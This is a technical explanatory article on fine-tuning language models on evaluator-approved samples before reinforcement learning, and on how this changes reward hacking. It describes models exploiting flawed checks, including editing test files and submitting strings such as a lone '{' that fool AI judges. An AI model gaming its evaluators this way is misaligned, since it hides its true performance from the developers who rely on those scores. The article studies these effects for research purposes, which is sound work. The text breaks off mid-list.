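# Fine-tuning on evaluator-approved samples before reinforcement learning, and its effect on reward hacking

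## What evaluator-filtered fine-tuning is and why it precedes reinforcement learning

Evaluator-filtered fine-tuning trains a language model on responses that an automatic check has accepted. Developers collect many responses to a set of prompts, discard those that fail the check, and train the model to imitate the rest. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses and the same check, or a similar one, scores them. Such checks have flaws, and training against them can teach a model to exploit those flaws instead of doing the task. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results on whether the filtering stage speeds up or hinders that exploitation.

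### Basic terms

A *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns probability π(a|x) to each possible response a. The *evaluator* scores those responses. For code, it is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. Advice and essays have no such tests, so developers use an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade responses) or a *reward model*. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes a reward model as a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses and returns a single number.

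Suppose a programmer wants a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 2020, 2023 and 2024. A function that returns "true" for every year divisible by four passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900. A function that returns "true" only for 2020 and 2024 also passes, but it gets other leap years wrong. Both programs get the full *proxy reward*, the score the evaluator gives, but their *true reward*, the score a perfect check of the task would give, is zero. Both are *exploits*, though the first looks like an ordinary mistake and the second like cheating.

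Measuring exploits requires a task whose true reward is easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and may change either. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True", and the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. The paper uses *reward hacking* for any single response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. More broadly, the term means training that raises the proxy reward through exploits while true performance stalls or falls.

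*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make a fixed set of responses more probable. It has no way to mark a response as bad, so any exploit in the set becomes more probable too.

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the policy itself produces during training. The common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives response i an advantage:

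A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the accepted one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the rest about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing to learning.

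Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure the drift by *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the current policy's probability for a response, π(a|x), and the starting model's, taken over responses drawn from the current policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. *Llama 2* (2023), which documents the training of Meta's chat models, reports that this penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking.

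### Rejection sampling, step by step

The usual way to build the filtered training set is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call a standard method for training language-model agents. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, break it into three steps:

1. Sample k responses to each prompt.
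2. Score every response with the evaluator and keep the highest-scoring ones. With a pass/fail check, these are normally the accepted responses.
3. Fine-tune the policy to maximise the sum of log π(a|x) over the prompts and responses kept.

With a graded score, developers tend to keep only the highest-scoring sample for each prompt. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers typically drew between 10 and 30 samples and kept the one a reward model scored highest. With a pass/fail check, the number of samples kept depends on the *acceptance rate*, the share that pass. For *Polar* (2026), a system for training coding agents, developers ran a model on 1,638 software tasks and kept the 504 runs (30.8%) whose final patch passed every required test. Acceptance exceeded 50% in some code repositories and fell below 20% in others, so the kept runs were skewed towards easier tasks.

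Other rules often supplement the evaluator. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that answer questions about weather data, kept at most two fully correct runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. Such rules also shape the policy, even though they don't measure correctness.

The effect of filtering depends on which model wrote the samples. When they come from the model being trained, filtering can only change how often it does things it already does. A stronger teacher can supply methods, including exploits, that the student would rarely or never produce. For *Marathoner* (2026), developers had the large model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks, selected runs by task reward, and fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 40,820 of those runs. Meta used both arrangements for Llama 2. It sampled only from its largest chat model, which has 70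 billion parameters, and trained both that model and the smaller ones on those samples.

Filtering responses with an evaluator also differs from showing the model the evaluator's criteria before it writes. In plain rejection sampling, the model writes a response and the evaluator then accepts or rejects it. Developers can instead put the correct answer, the tests or the grading rubric into the prompt. STaR, an earlier method that Xiong and colleagues compare with rejection sampling, includes a step like this for hard problems, where the model is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Criteria in the prompt can change how often exploits occur, because the model can work backwards from what will pass, whereas a filter can only select exploits the model has already produced.

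### Where the stage sits in real pipelines

Meta trained Llama 2's chat models in successive versions. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint, and then sampled again. Both steps used scores from reward models trained on human preferences.

DeepSeek fine-tuned on filtered data twice when training DeepSeek-R1. It first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It then sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept responses with a correct final answer and a readable format, had another model polish them, and fine-tuned a fresh policy on thousands of the results before starting reinforcement learning. Near the end of that stage, DeepSeek sampled again, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning responses, added about 200,000 examples of other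 kinds, ran SFT on the combined set, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the R1 process the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba mirrored it for its larger Qwen 3 models.

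*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026) describes a clear example of this arrangement, used to train a model for agents in the physical world. The developers ran one stage of reinforcement learning, then drew four samples per query from the resulting policy. They kept only samples that passed the same reward function and two further filters, leaving about a million examples. They fine-tuned a clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples and started a second stage of reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

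The order of SFT and reinforcement learning varies between developers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field with SFT and then GRPO, and merged the experts into one model. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, ran SFT after reinforcement learning for three of their models. In one phase of that SFT, they used every sample without checking correctness.

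### Why developers do not start with reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning usually comes first because a weak policy earns too little reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every attempt in each group failed, and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. More elaborate algorithms did not fix this problem in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), where four methods all ended with zero success on a task that the base model never solved. Every algorithm tested did learn a version of the task that the base model solved about 20% of the time.

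SFT can supply the missing variation in reward well before the model is good at the task. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which studies less common programming languages, explains that most of the base model's programs contain syntax errors and receive almost no reward. After SFT, the programs at least compile and run, and some pass more tests than others, which gives GRPO enough variation to learn from.

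*ExecCritic* (2026) used this sequence to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write software tests that fail on buggy code and pass once the bug is fixed. Training began with SFT on 5,000 runs from a stronger teacher, which were only partly filtered. Each run had to follow the submission format and produce a test that failed on the buggy code, but nobody checked whether the test passed on the corrected code. Success rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after SFT and to 62.2% after GRPO. When GRPO started from the base model instead, reward stayed low and erratic.

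The same experiment shows that models with similar scores after SFT can improve by very different amounts during reinforcement learning, so a warm start shouldn't be judged by its immediate score alone. A different teacher, whose data left out the reasoning, brought the model to 35.4% after SFT, not far behind, but reinforcement learning then raised it only to 36.2%. The cause is unclear because the teachers differed in more than one respect.

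Rejection sampling, like reinforcement learning, fails when the model never succeeds, because the filter has no samples to keep. Developers then need a teacher, an easier task or extra information in the prompt. Developers sometimes fine-tune first for reasons other than a weak policy. R1-Zero had no SFT stage, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek describes its reasons for fine-tuning R1 first as "primarily product-driven", since R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

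### Two opposed predictions

Fine-tuning on filtered samples may teach a model exploits that reinforcement learning then makes more frequent. The evaluator accepts some exploits along with honest solutions, and SFT trains the model to imitate both. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces, so a small rise in a rare behaviour can matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1's training used 512 responses per step. At that rate, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability would appear about once in 2,000 steps, while one with a 1% probability would appear about five times per step. Khalifa and colleagues found evidence for this effect. About 1.2% of their filtered teacher samples were exploits, and after SFT on that set, several models that had not hacked under direct reinforcement learning began to do so, although a few stayed largely resistant.

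The opposite prediction is that filtering supplies honest ways to earn reward, so exploits gain less. If most accepted samples are honest, SFT raises the rate of honest success, which reduces the advantage GRPO gives each accepted response. For a pass/fail reward with acceptance rate p, that advantage is √((1 − p)/p). An exploit that is the only accepted response among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, but if 12 of the 16 pass, its advantage is about 0.6. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives a related result for a small model trained on multiplication. Training on prompts where a given wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability across the model, and training on prompts where it is rejected lowers it. As the overall pass rate rises, the balance shifts against the wrong answer, so it can grow more common early in training and less common later. The derivation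 rests on simplifying assumptions that the paper's own base models violate, and the paper does not compare filtered with unfiltered starts, so the result supports the mechanism more than the prediction.

### A comparison that would separate them

The two mechanisms can operate in the same run, so a single before-and-after measurement will not distinguish them. A suitable experiment would run reinforcement learning from four starting points with identical settings, including the prompts, evaluator, KL penalty and number of steps.

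| Starting point | Fine-tuning set | What the arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Unfiltered | All samples | Against base: the effect of imitation |
| Evaluator-filtered | Samples the evaluator accepts | Against unfiltered: the effect of the filter |
| True-filtered | Samples a perfect check accepts | Against evaluator-filtered: the effect of exploits that passed |

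If the planted exploits have the larger effect, the evaluator-filtered arm should begin hacking before both the base arm and the true-filtered arm. If the supply of honest solutions has the larger effect, it should begin later than the base arm and behave much like the true-filtered arm. It is also quite possible that the evaluator-filtered arm will begin hacking later than the base arm but sooner than the true-filtered arm. The filter would then seem protective in an experiment that compared it only with the base arm, and harmful in one that compared it only with the true-filtered arm.

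The effect of the unfiltered arm depends on where the samples come from. When the model generates them itself, SFT on all of them doesn't push it in any systematic direction, because the average gradient of log π(a|x) over a policy's own responses is zero. Any change comes from training repeatedly on a finite sample. When the samples come from a teacher, the model picks up the teacher's format, skill and bad habits, and can differ greatly from the base model.

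Filtering also changes the size of the training set and the mix of prompts in it, as the uneven acceptance rates in Polar suggest. A fair test would match both across the fine-tuned arms. Khalifa and colleagues controlled for size in a follow-up experiment by holding the set at 2,000 examples and replacing clean samples with exploits until exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20%. Their main experiment has the base arm and an evaluator-filtered arm that uses a teacher's samples. Zephyrus-R1 compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) comes closest to comparing evaluator-filtered with true-filtered data, since it removes suspected exploits from the accepted samples before supervised fine-tuning, but it measures the model after that step and does not follow it with reinforcement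 learning.

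## What one round of filtering does to the rate of exploits

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers coding prompts correctly 19% of the time, exploits the tests 1% of the time and fails them the other 80%. After one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, if SFT reproduces the accepted samples exactly, the new policy is correct 95% of the time and exploits the tests 5% of the time. Exploits and correct answers have both become five times as common.

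### An evaluator that accepts or rejects

Write p for the acceptance rate on a prompt x. Under exact fitting, the policy after filtering is

π′(a|x) = π(a|x) / p if the evaluator accepts a, and 0 otherwise.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the share of responses the evaluator accepts. The relative probabilities of accepted responses therefore stay the same. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write the exploit rate as p × q, where q is the share of accepted responses that are exploits. In the example, filtering raises p from 0.20 to 1 and leaves q at 0.05. The average proxy reward depends only on p, so a developer can see it rise from 20% to 100% but can't tell from it what share of accepted responses are exploits.

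Filtering multiplies the exploit rate most for weak policies, which are also the ones that most need a warm start. If the evaluator accepts 80% of a policy's samples, an exploit with a 1% rate rises only to 1.25%, but if it accepts 20%, the exploit rises to 5%.

The exploit share also depends on what the developer wants. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and had Claude check the reasoning. Among responses with the right final answer, 26.28% contained flawed reasoning. Those responses are exploits only if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as the right number. In that case q is about 0.26, and a filter that checks only final answers would leave q unchanged.

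### A judge that accepts a pattern only sometimes

Test suites usually give the same program the same verdict every time. An AI judge may accept a trick on one occasion and reject it on another, so each kind of exploit has its own false-positive rate. The filter then changes a pattern's propensity as follows:

new propensity = old propensity × false-positive rate / mean acceptance rate

Lyu, Zhao and Qin report experimental values for these quantities. They call the product of propensity and false-positive rate *exposure* and use it to predict which flaw reinforcement learning exploits first. Filtering makes a pattern more common if the judge accepts it more often than the average response, and rarer if the judge accepts it less often. The next table gives an invented example with a mean acceptance rate of 20%.

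| Response | Share before filtering | Chance of acceptance | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 17% | 100% | 85% |
| Pattern A | 4% | 60% | 12% |
| Pattern B | 6% | 10% | 3% |
| Other wrong answers | 73% | 0% | 0% |

Pattern A triples in frequency and pattern B halves, although both are exploits that the judge should never accept. The share of exploits among accepted samples also no longer stays fixed. It is 15% here, but would fall to about 8% if the same judge graded the new policy, because the judge still rejects both patterns some of the time.

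In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted fixed strings as answers to 471 mathematics problems and recorded how often several AI judges marked them correct. One small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted a lone "{" on 13% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 37%. In the first steps of training on hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses. If this judge accepted 20% of responses overall, keeping only the ones it approved would cut the share that use "{" by about a third and nearly double the share that use "Thought process:".

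A second judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the first, accepted the two strings on 63% and 61% of problems. Filtering with it would roughly triple the rate of each. This judge was more accurate than the first on the policy's ordinary answers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 against 0.933, so accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to what a filter will strengthen. The multipliers are calculated from the measured acceptance rates, because Lyu and colleagues did not filter training data with these judges.

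### Graded scores and best-of-n

With graded scores, the usual filter is *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner when no two responses have the same score. Let F(a) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than response a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns a with probability

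F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

The difference F(a) − F⁻(a) is π(a|x), so the probability that a wins is at most n × π(a|x). This is because a response must appear among the n draws to win, and it appears n × π(a|x) times on average. Meta drew 10 to 30 samples per prompt for Llama 3, so one round of filtering could make any one response at most 10 to 30 times as likely, however flawed the reward model was.

Few responses come near that limit. When each individual response is rare, filtering multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u of the score distribution by about n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, that factor is nearly 14 at the 99th percentile and 3.3 at the 90th. Below roughly the 83rd percentile it is less than 1, so an exploit with a merely decent score becomes less common. An exploit becomes much more common only if the reward model scores it near the top.

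Filtering also increases the rate of common exploits by a smaller factor, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose a family of exploits always scores higher than everything else and n is 30. If the policy produces it 0.01% of the time, the winner is an exploit 0.3% of the time, almost the full thirtyfold increase. If the policy produces it 1% of the time, the winner is an exploit 26% of the time, a 26-fold increase.

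The same reasoning shows how far best-of-n moves the policy overall. For continuous scores, averaging the logarithm of n × uⁿ⁻¹ over the winners gives a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 1.84 for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 30, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. It is close to exact when no single response is likely enough to appear twice among the n samples, but can be far off otherwise. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence is at most log 2, about 0.69, for any n. A pass/fail filter produces a divergence of exactly log(1/p), where p is the acceptance rate, or 1.61 when p is 20%.

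A particular exploit can become much more common even when the KL divergence is small. One that grows from 0.01% to 0.16% of responses under best-of-16 has increased by the maximum factor of 16, but it adds less than 0.005 to the total divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also tabulates the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the original policy's responses, and bounds it by n − 1 − log n, about 12.2 for n = 16. This implies that decreases have no comparable limit, so best-of-n can nearly eliminate low-scoring responses.

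### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied the same kind of cap as a safety measure. Her 2016 paper concerns agents whose utility function leaves out something their designers care about. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in some trusted base distribution by that utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any harm that is never negative, then,

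expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

A pass/fail filter with acceptance rate p is a quantilizer with q = p. The same bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, but best-of-n selects lower-scoring responses on average than a quantilizer does. The average winner of best-of-10 is at about the 91st percentile of the original scores, while the average response from the top 10% is at the 95th. Taylor proved that no strategy under the same bound gets a higher expected proxy reward than a quantilizer.

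*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their own environment, illustrates the appeal of mild filtering with a heap of apples. If only one is rotten, a random pick from the good-enough ones is very likely safe, whereas hard optimisation might select only bad apples. This depends on rotten apples being rare before filtering. If filtering keeps the top 10% of samples (q = 0.1), a base rate of exploits of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 1,000, but a base rate of 5% becomes at most 50%, which is too weak a limit to offer useful protection.

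Taylor's setting offers some reason to expect a low base rate of exploits. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Human demonstrations would then contain few of the failures the teacher forgot. Developers lack this assurance when the samples come from a language model, because they did not choose its habits and may not have examined them.

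Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a method very close to filtered fine-tuning. He trained small networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, in three simulated tasks where the proxy differed from the true reward. These networks earned more true reward than reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks, because those agents learned to game the proxy.

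Filtering did less well when compared with plain imitation. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitating all of them in a task with a hopping robot, but did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of these was Mountain Car, where the agent should finish quickly but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. So, consistent with the arithmetic, a filter can be much safer than fully optimising a flawed proxy and still be worse than no filter.

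Taylor's bound holds only if training stops after the selection. If reinforcement learning follows, later updates can keep multiplying an exploit's frequency past the bound. Developers have a strong incentive to continue training. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does not expect limiting optimisation to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it would significantly reduce performance.

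### Why hard prompts supply more exploits

A prompt with no accepted samples adds nothing to the training set. If each sample has probability p of being accepted, the chance of at least one acceptance in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A prompt with a 5% acceptance rate therefore has a 19% chance of contributing after 4 samples and 56% after 16.

Ordinary rejection sampling therefore leans towards easy prompts, as it did for Polar. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a public training set built by rejection sampling on competition problems. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection, but more than half of those problems had no accepted response in the filtered set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the responses.

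The hard prompts that do survive bring a higher exploit share with them. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, apply Bayes' theorem to an evaluator that accepts every correct response and a fraction ε of the incorrect ones. If the policy is correct with probability α, then

exploit share = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε set at 1% for illustration, the share depends on difficulty like this:

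| Correct rate on the prompt | Acceptance rate | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

The evaluator is equally fallible in every row. Exploits take over in the lower rows because honest successes disappear.

To check the prediction, Rao and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed before the evaluator accepted one, then asked human experts to regrade the accepted responses. The experts rejected 28% of responses to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two large language models also regraded the responses. Their rejection rates followed the same trend but reached only 24.4% and 12.6% in the hardest group. A developer who audited a filtered set with either model would have missed at least half of the bad samples in that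 group.

The formula assumes the same ε for every prompt, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For instance, a random guess passes more often on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested fit the assumption fairly well, accepting 14.7% of the exploit patterns on both hard and easy problems. But the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses overall on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. If such a judge accepted a particular string 63% of the time, filtering would triple the string's frequency on hard problems and barely change it on easy ones.

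Sampling more does not change the exploit share on a given prompt, but it brings in prompts where the share is high. Rao and colleagues showed this by replacing the reference answer with "0" on 20% of their problems. With 2 samples per problem, the model produced a response matching the false answer in 4.3% of cases, and with 16 samples it did so in 28.1%. After four rounds of training, the 16-sample model still scored higher on a set of mathematics benchmarks, at 19.1% compared with 12.7% for the 2-sample model, partly because 2 samples per problem left so little to train on. Their training method also makes rejected responses less likely, which SFT does not do, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to SFT.

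*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a similar result for graded scores. On a hard prompt, the chance that best-of-n returns an unacceptable response that looks acceptable rises with n, until n is large enough to make a good response likely.

### A fixed number per prompt or one global threshold

How much hard prompts matter depends on how the developer combines them with easy ones. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses to each of two prompts, an easy one that it solves 80% of the time and a hard one that it solves 1% of the time, and the evaluator again accepts 1% of wrong responses. The easy prompt yields 800 correct responses and 2 exploits, while the hard prompt yields 10 correct responses and about 10 exploits.

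If the developer keeps every response that passes, the training set has 822 responses, and about 12 of them (1.5%) are exploits. If the developer keeps 20 passing responses from each prompt, about 25% of the set is exploits. The quota stops the easy prompt from crowding out the hard one, which also gives the hard prompt's exploits far more weight.

Some methods also draw extra samples on hard prompts, because a model has the most to learn from problems it rarely solves. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each mathematics problem 2 attempts, gives those still unsolved 10 more, and then gives the remainder 100. The risk of collecting exploits instead depends on the evaluator. If a prompt has a correct rate of 0.1% and ε is 1%, 100 attempts produce an accepted response about two times in three, and about 91% of accepted responses are exploits. Reducing ε to 0.01% cuts that share to 9%.

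With graded scores, a developer can keep either the best of n samples for each prompt (best-of-n) or every sample above one global score. Best-of-n keeps a sample for every prompt, including those on which all n attempts were bad. A global threshold drops most of those prompts, but it keeps one if an exploit scores high enough, and that prompt may then contribute only exploits. Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely on each prompt. A global threshold that admits 10% of all samples limits the increase to tenfold only on average over the whole set. On a prompt where 0.1% of samples clear the threshold, fitting the kept samples exactly would make each of them 1,000 times as likely.

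### Where real fine-tuning departs from the arithmetic

Exact fitting is the least realistic assumption. SFT cannot mark a response as bad, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that methods with this limit were slow to move probability from low-reward to high-reward responses. A real policy that started at 20% acceptance would probably stop well short of 100% after one round, so its rates of correct answers and exploits would both be lower than calculated.

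Lyu and colleagues roughly measured how often a model reproduces exploits from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing a few of them with exploit strings. Strings that made up 2.0% of the examples later appeared in 1.87% to 2.58% of the model's responses, while those that made up 1.0% appeared in only 0.39% to 0.66%. Predicting the same rate in the responses as in the training data was therefore about right for the more common strings and roughly twofold too high for the rarer ones, although six small checkpoints cannot establish a general rule.

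Finite sampling matters most for the rarest exploits. If one kind of exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 accepted responses, a training set of 2,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. Otherwise, it contains at least one, which is at least five times the expected share. The 1 in 10,000 rate is only an average over many such sets.

The formulas also treat each prompt separately. If SFT fitted every prompt exactly and independently, keeping 20 responses or 800 from the easy prompt would not affect the policy's behavior on the hard one. Quotas matter because training on one prompt changes the model's behavior on others. For example, exploit strings replaced the answers to one set of problems in Lyu and colleagues' training data, and the model later produced those strings on different problems.

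This spread also affects the judge's multiplier. Some of the judges used a deterministic setting and gave the same verdict each time a question was repeated, so a 30% false-positive rate could mean that an exploit always passes on 30% of problems and never passes on the rest. The multiplier holds for the training set as a whole if the original policy used the exploit equally often on every problem. It holds on each problem only if the new policy also uses the exploit equally often on every problem. A model that learned which problems the judge gets wrong would use the exploit mainly on those, where it always earns the reward.

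## Repeated filtering and how it differs from reinforcement learning

Developers often filter more than once. *Expert iteration* repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds, and each round samples from the model the previous round produced. The effects of selection compound across rounds, so a limit that holds for one round may not hold for several.

### The algorithm and its variants

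Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran a typical version on school mathematics problems:

1. Draw 96 solutions to every training question from the latest model.
2. Discard wrong answers and duplicates.
3. Add the remaining solutions to those kept in earlier rounds.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the combined set.
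5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy on separate validation questions stops rising.

Versions differ in which model they start from in step 4. STaR restarts from the pretrained model, as do Havrilla and colleagues, who found that restarting was crucial for the best performance. RAFT, the version that Xiong and colleagues tested, continues from the current model.

Restarting does not undo the selection. If SFT reproduced its training set exactly, a restarted model and a continued one would end up identical. In practice, SFT fits the set only partly, so a restarted model keeps more of its original behavior and carries an exploit into the next round only to the extent that it relearns it from the training set. Pooling samples across rounds has the opposite effect, because an exploit that passes once stays in the set even if later models stop producing it.

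Removing duplicates also changes the exploit share. One of Havrilla and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models produced only 3.7 distinct correct solutions per question in 96 attempts. Suppose 30 attempts pass: 29 copies of three honest solutions, and one exploit. The exploit makes up 3% of the accepted samples before duplicates are removed and 25% after. An exploit repeated word for word 20 times would also count once, so removing duplicates raises the share of rare exploits and lowers the share of common ones.

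### Pass/fail filters approach a limit

If the model exactly fits the filtered distribution and the evaluator is a deterministic pass/fail check, a second round on the same prompts changes nothing. After the first round, the model produces only responses that the evaluator accepts, so the acceptance rate p and the multiplier 1/p are both 1.

If each round only partly fits the policy to the filtered samples, later rounds bring it closer to the filtered distribution. For example, if the earlier policy, which is correct 19% of the time and exploits the tests 1% of the time, moves halfway to the filtered distribution in each round, it reaches 57% correct and 3% exploits after one round, 76% and 4% after two, and 85.5% and 4.5% after three. The ratio of correct solutions to exploits stays at 19 to 1, so exploits never exceed 5%, no matter how many rounds are run.

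Gains from real self-training shrink in a similar way. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) measured how often at least one of eight samples passed a verifier and repeated the whole training process four times. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first round's on the easier problems and just over half on the harder ones.

Exploits can exceed the limit in two ways. First, as the policy improves, it may produce accepted samples on prompts that had none at first, and accepted samples on hard prompts like these contain the largest share of exploits. Second, the model may learn an exploit on one prompt and use it on others.

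An AI judge that gives varying verdicts keeps selecting after the first round. If it accepts response a with probability f(a), independently each time, then after k rounds of exact fitting

share of a ∝ π(a|x) × f(a)ᵏ.

In the earlier example, the judge always accepted correct solutions and accepted pattern A 60% of the time. Pattern A rises from 4% to 12% in the first round, then falls to 7.8% in the second and 4.8% in the third, so stopping after one round would leave it near its peak. But if the judge accepts an exploit more reliably than correct solutions, the exploit gains on them with each round. For example, if the judge always accepts the exploit but accepts correct solutions only 90% of the time, an exploit that starts out 19 times rarer than correct solutions catches up after about 28 rounds.

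### Graded scores keep compounding

Best-of-n with continuous scores has no such early limit. The best of four responses, each of which was already the best of four, is the best of 16. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states that if no two responses tie, k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ, so three rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-64. By the formula for best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy grows from 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) after one round to 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three. Each later round adds close to log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

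Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound. It becomes looser as repeated selection concentrates the policy on a few responses, but the exploit rate can still climb quickly. The next table assumes exact fitting and shows a family of exploits that starts at 0.01% of responses and always outscores everything else.

| Rounds | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
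| 1 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 34% | 93% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. For continuous scores, the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile among the starting policy's responses, and the penalty has weight 1/(n − 1). With repeated best-of-4, the weight is 1/3 after one round, 1/15 after two and 1/63 after three, so each extra round is equivalent to loosening the penalty in a single reinforcement learning run.

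Their experiments on summarising news articles followed the predicted pattern. When they trained a model to match best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of a fixed starting policy, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest n. When they moved the starting policy forward every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising even with best-of-2. This was the proxy reward, and they warn that too large an n eventually over-optimises it. Google DeepMind used a version of the method to train Gemma 1.1, a family of open models.

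However, the method adds a policy-gradient term to SFT. The model was slower to reach high-scoring responses with SFT alone, so the table probably overstates the speed of plain expert iteration.

### How the updates differ

Expert iteration trains only on accepted samples, while GRPO and PPO also lower the probability of responses that score below a baseline. This matters less than it might seem for the first step after sampling. Let p be the acceptance rate on a prompt and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The average updates are:

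- SFT on accepted samples: ∇p / p
- plain policy gradient: ∇p
- GRPO with a large group: ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

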